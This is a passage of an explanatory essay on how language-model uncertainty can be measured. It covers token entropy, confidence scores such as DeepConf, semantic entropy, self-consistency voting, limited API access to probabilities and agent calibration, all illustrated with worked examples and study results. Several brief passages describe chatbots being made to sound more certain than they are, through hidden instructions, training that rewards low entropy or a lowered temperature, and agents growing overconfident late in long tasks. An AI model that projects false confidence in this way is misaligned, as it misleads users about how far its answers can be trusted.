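"I'm 80% sure" is a report, whether a person or a chatbot says it. A chatbot's report is part of its answer, so any pressure in training towards confident-sounding text applies to it too.

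Even when a model has an estimate to draw on, its report of that estimate can vary. Kumaran and colleagues recorded Gemma's confidence twice for the same questions and answers, once in the run where it answered and once in a later run. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so each accounted for only about 40% of the variation in the other.

The estimate that Gemma forms at the line break is more like the doubt behind a person's "um". It arises before anyone asks for it, and nobody put it there to influence a reader. But people can hear an "um", whereas a reader learns about Gemma's estimate only if the model reports it or someone with access to the activations measures it.

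A model's report of its own confidence is also easy to fake, since a company that wants its chatbot to sound certain can add a line to the chatbot's hidden instructions.

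## What do token probabilities and entropy show about an answer?

A chatbot computes token probabilities whenever it answers, whether or not anyone asks about confidence, so they are the most obvious machine equivalent of a pause or an "um".

Token entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is minus the sum of p log p, where p is each token's probability, and base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. For example, a model that has written "The Suez Canal opened in" might give 1869 a probability of 0.9, and 1859 and 1867 a probability of 0.05 each. (Models often split a date into several tokens, but this example treats it as one for simplicity.) The three terms are 0.137, 0.216 and 0.216, so the entropy is about 0.57 bits. If the probabilities were 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, it would be about 1.56 bits. The entropy would be zero if the model put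 all its probability on one token, and about 1.58 bits if it divided it evenly among the three.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are across all the possible tokens, while the reader sees only the token that the program picked. If a model puts 0.4 on 1869 and 0.6 on 1859, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If it puts 0.4 on 1869 and 0.01 on each of 60 other years, the entropy is 4.5 bits. The probability of 1869 is the same in both cases, but the entropy is much lower in the first, where the model favours 1859.

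### Combining token scores

Most answers contain many tokens, so a developer has to combine their scores. Suppose an answer has five tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.95, 0.3, 0.99 and 0.98. The table shows the results of several common methods for combining them.

| Method | Score | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply them all | 0.25 | Longer answers score lower |
| Multiply, then adjust for length | 0.76 | Easy tokens hide a doubtful one |
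| Average | 0.82 | Easy tokens hide a doubtful one |
| Take the minimum | 0.30 | One odd choice of word decides the score |
| Take the lowest average of two neighbouring tokens | 0.625 | The result depends on the size of the window |

The weaknesses are serious in long answers. Multiplying the probabilities of a hundred tokens at 0.99 each gives 0.37, although the model was nearly certain of every token. If one of those hundred is a date with a probability of 0.3, the average is still 0.98. The last method in the table uses a sliding window, which averages a short stretch of tokens, moves along by one and repeats. Developers can combine entropies in the same ways, but look for the highest value instead of the lowest.

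### Doubt about wording and doubt about facts

Entropy is high whenever a model could continue in several ways, even if all of them are true. A model that is nearly certain of a date could still begin its answer with "The", "It" or "In". Suppose it gives these words probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and later gives 1869 a probability of 0.9. The two entropies are 1.56 and 0.57 bits, which average 1.06. A second model is nearly certain how to begin but divides its probability among three dates, so its entropies are 0.57 and 1.56 bits. The average is the same, but the second answer is much more likely to be wrong.

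People also hesitate over phrasing, but a listener can often tell from where the pause falls whether the speaker doubts the fact or is only choosing words. Averaging token probabilities or entropy over the whole answer doesn't show where the uncertainty was.

In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested five reasoning models on difficult mathematics and science questions and found other ways in which the form of a text affects these scores. Tokens that contained digits, mathematical symbols or formatting had higher certainty on average than word-like tokens. A response full of equations may therefore score higher than one in prose without being more likely to be right. When a word took up several tokens, the later pieces had higher certainty than the first, probably because the first piece largely settles which word it will be. Leaving out these later pieces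 didn't consistently help.

Semantic entropy accounts for differences in wording more directly, by grouping answers to the same question by meaning before measuring how much they vary, but it requires several answers to each question.

### Hard questions and wrong answers

A score may separate right answers from wrong ones only because it detects which questions are hard. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that a model answers ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once. If every answer to the first question scores one and every answer to the second scores zero, the AUROC is 0.9 across all 20 answers but 0.5 within each question. The score therefore can't identify the one right answer to the second question.

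The researchers therefore measured the two abilities separately. The table gives averages over the five models, and chance is 0.5 in both columns. "Logit gap" is the difference between the log probabilities of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. "Self-certainty" is the average negative log probability of the top 20 tokens, and is high when the most likely token has nearly all the probability.

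| Score, averaged over the whole response | Ranking questions by how often the model gets them right | Ranking right answers above wrong ones to the same question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.740 | 0.615 |
| Self-certainty | 0.733 | 0.615 |
| Entropy | 0.664 | 0.532 |
| Probability of the most likely token | 0.659 | 0.528 |

Entropy predicted the difficulty of a question fairly well but was barely better than chance for choosing between answers to it. The two scores that give more weight to unlikely tokens did better at both.

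When Zhou and colleagues pooled all the answers, the logit gap had an AUROC of 0.80, which is better than the invented quiz player's pauses. But about 99% of the pairs in that comparison came from different questions, so the figure mostly reflects how hard the questions were for the model. A signal of difficulty is still useful, because a reader usually has one answer to each of several questions and wants to know which to check.

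### A confidence score that mostly measured length

A popular method called DeepConf uses token confidence to choose between several reasoning traces for the same problem. It scores each token by self-certainty, averages the scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens, and uses the lowest average as the trace's score, so a trace with a long uncertain stretch scores low. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) audited the method using a small reasoning model that wrote 16 traces for each of 500 mathematics problems.

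On competition problems, DeepConf's score separated right from wrong traces for the same problem with an AUROC of 0.585. Ranking the traces from shortest to longest gave 0.715. On easier school problems, the two figures were 0.625 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of DeepConf's score that length could explain, its AUROC was 0.486 on the competition problems and 0.520 on the school problems, neither reliably different from chance.

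The reason is partly statistical. A longer trace has more chances to contain a window of low confidence, just as the coldest day in ten years will usually be colder than the coldest day in one year, even if the climate hasn't changed. Averaging over 2,048 tokens would nearly remove this effect if each token's confidence varied independently, but confidence drifts slowly, so it can be low across a whole window.

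Mallappa checked this explanation by following single traces as they grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. On the competition problems, the lowest average fell by 0.74. Shuffling the same tokens, which removes the slow drift, reduced the fall to 0.15. In an artificial copy that kept the drift but randomised its timing, the lowest average fell by 1.10. The drift alone can therefore explain why long traces score badly.

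The audit is good evidence against using this score on this model, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepConf's reported gains came from much larger models and harder problems. Only 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Mallappa also tested only the harder of the two abilities that Zhou and colleagues distinguish, so the score might still help identify difficult questions.

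The recordings also contained something that looks like hesitation. When the model wrote a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", its confidence fell sharply and took about 50 tokens to recover. The dip had the same shape in right and wrong traces, and wrong traces contained only slightly more of these words (6.7 per thousand tokens compared with 5.8 on the competition problems). A single "Wait" is therefore very weak evidence about whether the answer is right.

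### How written reasoning inflates the answer's probability

A developer could avoid some of these problems by ignoring the reasoning and scoring only the final answer. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this with models that answer questions about images. They compared the same model with and without an instruction to reason in writing, and also tested a version trained to reason.

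Their main measure, the prediction rejection ratio, shows how much the error rate falls as one discards the least confident answers. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the probability of the whole final answer as the confidence score.

| Task | Direct answer | Instructed to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming breeds of cats and dogs | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 |
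| Questions that need general knowledge | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 |
| Expert-level questions | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 |
| Mathematics with images | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |

Answer probability ranked correct answers above wrong ones fairly well when the model answered directly, but did much worse after reasoning. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 64% with direct answers to 80% in the version trained to reason, while the ranking became almost random. On the expert-level questions, answer probability still predicted some errors with reasoning on.

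Welch and colleagues think that the model settles on an answer in the trace before stating it. By the time the model writes "3 inches", it has already concluded in the trace that the object is 3 inches long, so "3" is the obvious next token. This raises the answer's probability whether it is right or wrong. Similarly, a quiz player might argue for five minutes about a date, write 1859 on the answer sheet, and then read it out without hesitating, so that anyone who heard only the reading would miss the doubt.

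To test this, the researchers took 3,900 responses to the general-knowledge questions in which the trace mentioned the final answer. They masked each mention and recalculated the answer's probability. The ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 for direct answers. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. On the mathematics questions, masking the answer also improved the ranking, but masking random tokens made it considerably worse, perhaps because this removed steps that the answer depended on.

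This is strong evidence that repeating an answer inflates its probability. Length doesn't explain the inflation, because longer traces went with lower confidence. The models were fairly small, with up to 32 billion parameters, and the questions all involved images, so the effect may be larger or smaller for ordinary text. In four of the five models in Zhou and colleagues' text-only tests, the final answer's tokens distinguished right from wrong answers to the same question better than any other part of the response did. However, the average AUROC across all five models was only 0.633.

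### What the course of a trace reveals

If the final answer comes too late to show much doubt, the doubt may be visible earlier in the response. Zhou and colleagues found that the first 1,000 tokens of a response were about as useful as longer stretches for ranking questions by difficulty. Those tokens were nearly useless for telling right from wrong answers to the same question, and the last few hundred tokens worked better for that.

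The researchers applied both findings to the usual approach, in which a model answers each question 256 times and the most common answer is chosen. They stopped early on questions where the model's opening tokens were confident, which cut the number of tokens by 82%. They also gave more weight to answers with confident endings, which raised accuracy slightly, from 78.7% to 79.5%.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) propose that reasoning goes wrong in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early and continues with little further uncertainty, so the early part of the trace best predicts whether the answer is wrong. In persistent uncertainty, the uncertainty builds throughout, so the whole trace is the best predictor. They trained a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from entropy and similar features, using progressively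 longer opening sections of each trace. Of 23 combinations of models and question sets, they classed 14 as committed and nine as persistent, and their predictions held in 20.

That count makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers classed a combination as committed only if some early stretch predicted failure better than the full trace, so all 14 were bound to fit the prediction. They also chose the best of several stretches, which makes a positive difference likelier by chance. The early stretches' average advantage was only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two ways of failing are still plausible. A committed failure resembles the confident errors people make without hesitating.

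These results can be reconciled with Zhou and colleagues' finding that signs of a wrong answer appear late. Thoria and colleagues used one response per question, so their classifier could succeed by recognising difficult questions, and signs of difficulty appear early in both studies.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network on sequences of token confidence scores, without showing it the questions or the text. The network separated right from wrong traces better than simple averages did, and the end of the trace was generally the most informative part. When the researchers used the network's scores to weight votes between 128 answers, accuracy on school mathematics rose from 93.3% to 94.1%.

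The network clearly found some information, but Liu and colleagues didn't check whether trace length alone would do as well. Mallappa used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and found that length alone did at least as well as DeepConf's score, so the network may have learned partly to recognise long traces.

A score can rank answers well and still be far too high. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on mathematics problems. Three standard scores, based on the probabilities or entropies of the whole response, had average AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.74, but their calibration errors averaged 33 to 42 percentage points, mostly because the scores were too high. A developer could use them to decide which answers to check first but shouldn't show them to a reader as the chance that an answer is right.

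Li and colleagues reduced the average error to 13 points by counting the tokens at which two models' predictions of what should come next differed strongly. A response with no such tokens gets a confidence of 95%, and each one lowers it by nine points, to a minimum of 5%. The average AUROC was 0.75, so this count ranked answers about as well as the probabilities did. Longer traces have more places for predictions to differ, so length may account for part of this result too.

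### Who can see the probabilities

Anyone who runs a model with public weights can record its token probabilities. Mallappa recorded them for 22 million tokens in under an hour and a half on a single graphics card. Developers who use the leading commercial models usually can't record them, and access seems to be shrinking.

Developers can use Claude models through OpenAI's software, but Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the fields that normally request token probabilities as "Ignored". Thoria and colleagues left Claude out of their tests because it exposed no probabilities. They could collect only the 20 most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 200 from open models. Leaving out the less likely tokens makes entropy less accurate.

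Google let developers see Gemini's token probabilities, then removed the feature from newer models. Dong (2025) announced the feature for Google's cloud platform in July 2025, in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*. J_Kvt later asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, why the newer models didn't return token probabilities. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that the 3.X models no longer return them and that this is intended. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

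OpenAI's restrictions on token probabilities depend on whether the model is reasoning. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer quotes OpenAI's error message, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Developers in the thread got probabilities from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 by switching reasoning off, though asking for several alternative tokens often caused an error. According to *GPT 全模型接口*, a guide from EvoLink, which resells access to the models, users can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. If OpenAI still applies this rule, these models can't provide token probabilities.

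The official documentation and forum posts suggest that developers have little access to the probabilities of the newest models. However, the forum posts and the reseller's guide are weak evidence, and companies can change these settings at any time.

Li and colleagues' method partly gets around this problem, because two small open models can read another model's text and disagree about it. When they tested it on DeepSeek-V3.2 without using that model's probabilities, the calibration error was 14 to 16 points, compared with 32 to 40 for the model's stated confidence. The count often ranked answers less well than stated confidence did, but combining the two reduced the error and largely preserved the ranking. But the method needs the full reasoning text, which companies may also withhold. Anthropic's compatibility service, for example, doesn't return Claude's reasoning.

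### Entropy and the four tests

Entropy predicts correctness much better in some models than in others. When comparing answers to the same question, Zhou and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.67 for the smaller of two Gemma 4 models and 0.48 for the larger. Developers would therefore have to test the signal again for each new model, and users couldn't apply what they had learned from an old one.

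This measure comes closer to passing the second test, because the program calculates the probabilities to produce text, not to influence a reader. Training still affects them. Thoria and colleagues cite earlier work which found that training models to be helpful also concentrates their probability on far fewer continuations. Entropy can therefore fall without any increase in the model's knowledge. Some researchers also reward models directly for low entropy, which pushes the models to appear certain by this measure too.

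Entropy is harder to fake than a verbal hedge, but a developer can change it with one setting, temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours the most likely tokens. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 turns probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 into about 0.79, 0.21 and 0.01, which roughly halves the entropy from 1.56 to 0.79 bits. The change gives the model no new information about the date, but a user who received only the second entropy figure could not tell that the setting had lowered it.

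The last test is whether the signal reaches the reader alongside the claim. Entropy could do this precisely because every token has its own value, so a chatbot could shade "1869" without shading the rest of the sentence. Most users can't currently see these values. If the model has already written 1869 several times in its reasoning, the shading would show little doubt, even if most of the trace went back and forth between two dates.

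## What does agreement between repeated answers show?

A reader who can't see a model's token probabilities can learn more about them by repeating a question than by reading a single answer. Chatbots normally sample their tokens, so a model that puts 0.55 on 1869 and 0.40 on 1859 as the date for the Suez Canal will sometimes give one and sometimes the other. If it gives the same date ten times, it probably puts most of its probability on that date.

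### How the methods work

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the simplest way to use repeated answers. Their method, self-consistency, has a model work through a question several times and keeps the most common final answer. With 40 attempts per question, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM model from 56.5% to 74.4% on school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues argued that different lines of reasoning can lead to the same right answer, while wrong answers are less likely to match. If so, agreement, the share of attempts that give the most common answer, should also indicate how likely that answer is to be right.

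Counting matches is easy when the answers are numbers, but in ordinary prose "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing and don't match. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested a solution called semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The program samples several answers, usually ten, and a language model groups together any two that imply each other. The program then calculates the entropy of the groups, using each group's share of the answers as its probability.

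If six of ten answers mean 1869, three mean 1859 and one means 1867, their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The −p log p terms are 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332, so the semantic entropy is about 1.30 bits. If all ten answers meant the same year, the entropy would be zero, whether that year was 1869 or the incorrect 1859.

Uncertainty about wording inflates the entropy of a single answer. Grouping repeated answers by meaning removes that uncertainty, but it relies on judging correctly which answers mean the same thing. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1 October 1998 and others only to 1998. The full date implies the year but not vice versa, so the method put them in separate groups, which made the model look unsure.

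Scoring longer answers takes more steps. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions. This gives each claim its own score, much as the quiz player's "um" applied to one date.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy that ignored meaning. Farquhar and colleagues presented it as a way to catch arbitrary errors, which they call confabulations. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar wrong one. The researchers said the method doesn't help when a model has learned something false and repeats it.

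### Asking a person twice

Listeners in conversation rarely have this kind of evidence, because they normally hear one answer. An interviewer who asks the same question again an hour later comes closest to having it. If a witness first says that the car was blue and later that it was green, the interviewer has reason to doubt both answers.

A witness who says "blue" twice may only be remembering their first answer. A chatbot can't do this when it answers in separate conversations with no memory between them, so in that respect its repeated answers are better evidence than a person's. But they all come from one model with one set of misconceptions, so ten matching answers are much weaker evidence than ten witnesses who agree.

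Models also tend to be more consistent than people, whether or not they have good reason to be. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), when questions about values were reworded, people gave the same answer about 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models always did. These questions have no right answers, so the result doesn't measure accuracy. But if a model gives the same answer almost every time, a reader can't learn much about any particular answer from the model's consistency.

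### How well agreement finds errors now

Researchers still often compare newer methods with semantic entropy. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), semantic entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.84 on five sets of questions, similar to the original results.

Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, sampled five answers to each question and calculated the entropy of the final answers. They used this entropy to find questions on which at least one of the five answers was wrong. On school mathematics competition problems, the AUROC was 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.76 for DeepSeek R1. The choice of target inflates these scores, because whenever the five answers differ, at least one must be wrong.

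Unanimous answers are often right, but how often depends on the model and the questions. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), four models answered each question about legal documents twelve times. When all twelve of a model's answers matched, they were right 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the model.

Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement was a much less reliable sign of a correct answer on harder questions. For a course assignment, 53 students collected 265,000 answers from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per question. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. That answer was wrong for 48% of those questions.

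GPT-4.1's majority answers were right 48% of the time overall, and 52% of the time when at least 80% of its repeated answers to a question agreed. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, the same level of agreement raised accuracy from 52% to 64%. The larger model's answers agreed more often without being more accurate, which made their agreement less informative.

The students wrote their own prompts, nobody recorded the exact model versions, and a few of the questions may have had wrong answer keys. Ding later repeated part of the comparison with known versions and again found that GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller model but no more accurate. The models are also from 2025 and had no special training in reasoning. In a check of newer Claude models, with only 48 questions and ten answers to each, high-agreement answers were wrong 20% of the time for Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for Opus 4.7.

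Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content for only 56% of 48 questions. Repeating an identical prompt can't reveal this effect, because a model can choose option C in all 50 attempts and still choose a different answer when the options are reordered.

Lucky guesses also limit what agreement can show on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, estimates how much. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of its usable answers on GPQA Diamond right, where random guessing would score 25%. If the model either knew an answer or guessed at random, it knew about 18% and guessed the rest, so just over half of its right answers were lucky. No signal from the model could then separate lucky guesses from unlucky ones, which limits the AUROC to about 0.735. The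 observed AUROC of 0.605 is still poor, but less so compared with 0.735 than with 1.

### When a model repeats the same mistake

Agreement on a wrong answer can be high only if most attempts make the same mistake. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, a 2026 paper, uses this to work out when a majority can be trusted. If wrong answers always split evenly between two alternatives, neither could exceed 50% of the attempts, so any answer with more than half would have to be right. In the models tested, wrong answers were typically more concentrated than this.

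Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the extreme case by sampling 15 answers to each question and comparing them with the model's default answer. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. Semantic entropy detected errors that varied between attempts well, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROCs for self-consistent errors were only 0.36 to 0.54, and six of the eight were below chance.

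This failure was bound to happen because the researchers had selected these errors for being unanimous. Right answers sometimes vary a little, so a method that treats variation as doubt tends to rank them below unanimous mistakes. A more informative result is that, on science questions, larger models in two families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Checking for agreement therefore catches a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

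More recent models also repeat many of their mistakes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) describes a study by Zhang and colleagues in which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded each question without changing its meaning, 60% of the errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8. A user who rephrased a question to check the answer would often have got the same wrong answer again.

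A majority vote can make a right answer less likely. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time. A single answer has a 40% chance of being right, but a majority vote over 64 answers has only about a 5% chance. Bahuguna found that voting over 64 answers lowered accuracy on 57% of GPQA Diamond questions for one small model and 66% for another. Average accuracy still rose, from 34% to 37% for the first model and from 27% to 31% for the second, because voting helped a lot on some of the other questions.

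More attempts don't necessarily help. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) gave three open reasoning models 150 competition mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each. The majority answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the right answer appeared among the 16 attempts in only 43% of cases.

Ma and Zhang then had the same model make eight more attempts, which rarely produced clear support for a different answer. But when the original majority was wrong, the new attempts most often didn't agree enough on any answer. Users can therefore still treat disagreement as a sign of an error that voting can't correct.

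### How reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models differ from older models in many ways, so comparing the two doesn't show how reasoning itself affects agreement. Althoubi therefore used Qwen3, a family of open models whose written reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Two sizes of Qwen3, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, answered five sets of questions in both modes, and four other models answered the same questions. With each Qwen3 mode counted as a separate model, eight models answered 1,171 questions eight times each, giving 74,944 samples.

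Althoubi measured how similar the errors were with a collision index, which is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. The index is the number of pairs of wrong answers that match, divided by the total number of pairs. If a model gives five wrong answers and four are identical, 6 of the 10 possible pairs match, so the index is 0.6. It would be 0 if all five differed and 1 if all five were the same.

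The table gives the average index for each set of questions. The first three sets are mathematics problems with open answers, and the last two are multiple choice.

| Question set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
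| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of all ten going this way would be about one in a thousand. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they involve only two sets of weights, and several of the individual differences could be due to chance. The consistent direction is still fairly strong evidence that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often.

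Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so the errors that remained came from harder questions, where wrong answers might be more alike anyway. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparisons using only questions that the model got wrong at least twice in each mode. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, and the other nine showed a difference in the same direction as before. The preference for certain option letters that Ding found can't easily explain the difference, since both modes used the same weights and prompts.

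Even with reasoning off, Qwen3 wrote about 1,400 tokens per answer on average, so the experiment compares a lot of written working with a little. Althoubi also suggests that the results explain why agreement failed in Bahuguna's experiment, but that seems doubtful because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model.

In the same experiment, Althoubi trained a simple formula to predict correctness from six signals, including agreement, trace length and the average log probability of the answer's tokens. For the smaller Qwen3, a higher answer probability raised the predicted chance that the answer was right when reasoning was off (a weight of +0.13) and lowered it when reasoning was on (−0.18). The weight probably turns negative because the model has already settled on its answer in the trace, which is also how Welch and colleagues explained the inflated probabilities in their tests.

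This reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. A weight in a formula shows what a signal adds once the other five are known, and it can be negative even if higher values of that signal, taken alone, go with correct answers. In the larger Qwen3, the weight was negative in both modes. Still, it was negative in all four reasoning models, so a developer shouldn't assume that a high answer probability is a good sign in every model.

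### Fewer errors, but a larger share of them hidden

Reasoning also made errors rarer in Althoubi's results, which is a good reply to the worry about it. Qwen3 got fewer than half of its attempts right on an average of 37% of questions with reasoning off and 14% with it on. Voting is most likely to go wrong on these questions. Reasoning made them less common but made the errors on them more alike.

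Suppose a reader checks a model's answer only when its repeated attempts disagree. With reasoning off, the model gets 300 of 1,000 questions wrong and repeats the same wrong answer every time on 60 of them, so the reader catches 240 errors. With reasoning on, it gets 100 wrong and repeats the same wrong answer every time on 50, so the reader catches 50. The reader misses slightly fewer errors with reasoning on, but disagreement exposes only 50% of the model's errors instead of 80%.

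Agreement was a modestly weaker signal with reasoning on. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.95 to 0.96 with reasoning off and 0.92 to 0.94 with it on. On the other four question sets combined, it was 0.87 to 0.89 with reasoning off and 0.81 to 0.83 with it on. Agreement was still the best single signal Althoubi tested. A formula combining it with the other five signals did no better on average than agreement alone on question sets the formula hadn't been trained on.

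Giving more weight to confident answers in the vote didn't help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of models, question sets and weighting methods, and weighting was not significantly better than a plain majority vote in any of them. The weighted and plain votes produced the same answer 98.5% of the time. Zhou et al. and Liu et al. had reported small gains from similar weighting, but they used many more answers per question, which leaves more close votes that weighting can change.

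### Whether another model would notice

If a model keeps repeating an error, a different model might not share it. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They trained a small classifier on a second model's activations as it read the first model's answer. Adding this classifier to one based on the first model's own activations improved detection of self-consistent errors in every test. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87.

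Ding's results are less encouraging. On 15 GPQA Diamond questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option. Chance would produce about five such matches, given how often each model picked each letter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared consistent errors 3.5 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

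These findings are compatible because Tan and colleagues counted all of the first model's repeated errors, including those on questions the second model got right, while Ding counted only questions both models got wrong. Multiple-choice questions also offer few wrong answers, and question writers often choose tempting ones. It is therefore worth asking a second model, but its agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who learned the subject from different sources.

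Chaudhury and colleagues asked a single model to compare its own solutions in pairs. A ranking that changes from one round to the next may reveal doubt even when all the final answers agree. Adding this measure to answer entropy raised the AUROC on the mathematics problems from 0.82 to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.76 to 0.78 for DeepSeek R1, but it worsened Claude's results on questions that mainly required looking up facts.

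### What repeated answers cost

A quiz player's pause delays the listener by a second or two, but checking for agreement requires generating several answers to every question. According to *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), self-consistency often needs 10 to 40 attempts to give reliable gains. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) estimates that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much computation as a single answer. Reasoning adds to the total. In Althoubi's experiment, Qwen3 wrote about 6,300 tokens per answer with reasoning on, so eight attempts took about 50,000 tokens for one question.

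Developers can reduce the number of attempts by stopping once the answers clearly agree. In a simulation on Ding's data, such a rule used 60% fewer attempts without increasing errors. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) describes two other approaches: predicting how many attempts a question needs before starting, and sharing a fixed budget among many questions. Kossen and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations during a single pass. Probes need much less computation, but only someone with access to the activations can use them.

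The main advantage of agreement over token probabilities is that measuring it requires no special access. A patient user could ask the same question in ten new chats and compare the answers. But an ordinary chatbot shows only one answer, so most users never learn whether other answers would have matched it unless the developer displays them.

Lowering the temperature inflates agreement just as it reduces entropy. If a model gives 1869 a probability of 0.6 and 1859 a probability of 0.4, at a temperature of 0.1 it would answer 1869 about 98% of the time, and ten attempts would usually all give 1869.

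### Agents that act over many steps

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. Repeating the task means running every step again, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Two successful runs may also follow different routes, so the program can't simply compare them step by step.

Voting over a few runs may not be worth the cost. *Batch-of-Thought* reports that, for an agent that alternated between reasoning and acting, taking the majority answer from three runs roughly tripled the cost and lowered accuracy on GPQA questions by 2.5 percentage points. Three runs are very few, since their answers can easily all differ, but 40 runs of a long task would be expensive.

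An approach that takes less computation is to ask the agent how confident it is as it works. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, using four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

Good estimates for single steps wouldn't solve the problem either, as Lin and colleagues explain. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of each of 50 steps, is right about 99% of them, and needs every step to be right. If the errors are independent, only about 60% of runs succeed. If the errors all fall in the same 1% of runs, 99% succeed. The agent is perfectly calibrated on single steps in both cases. In practice the errors are related, because each step builds on earlier ones. Some failures also come from websites or tools that the agent can't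 assess by examining its own answers.

An average over all stages of a task can also hide overconfidence. Suppose an agent always estimates an 80% chance of success, and half of its runs are short and half long. If the short runs succeed 90% of the time and the long ones 70%, the agent looks calibrated overall but is overconfident on long tasks. Lin and colleagues found such late overconfidence in their experiments and recommend measuring calibration separately at several points during a run. A warning that comes only with the final answer may be too late, since the agent may already have acted, for example by sending an email.

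## Does the length of a model's reasoning show how unsure it is?

Measuring agreement requires several answers, but a quiz player's hesitation can be observed with just one. A chatbot's reply time reveals very little by itself, though it might seem the closest equivalent to hesitation. The amount of reasoning a model writes before it answers is more informative.

### Why delay alone reveals little

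A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token it produces. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, whether that token is "the" or part of a doubtful date (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Thinking is Enough?*). A model that gives 1869 a probability of 0.4 produces the date as quickly as it would at 0.99, whereas a person who half remembers the date has to keep searching for it.

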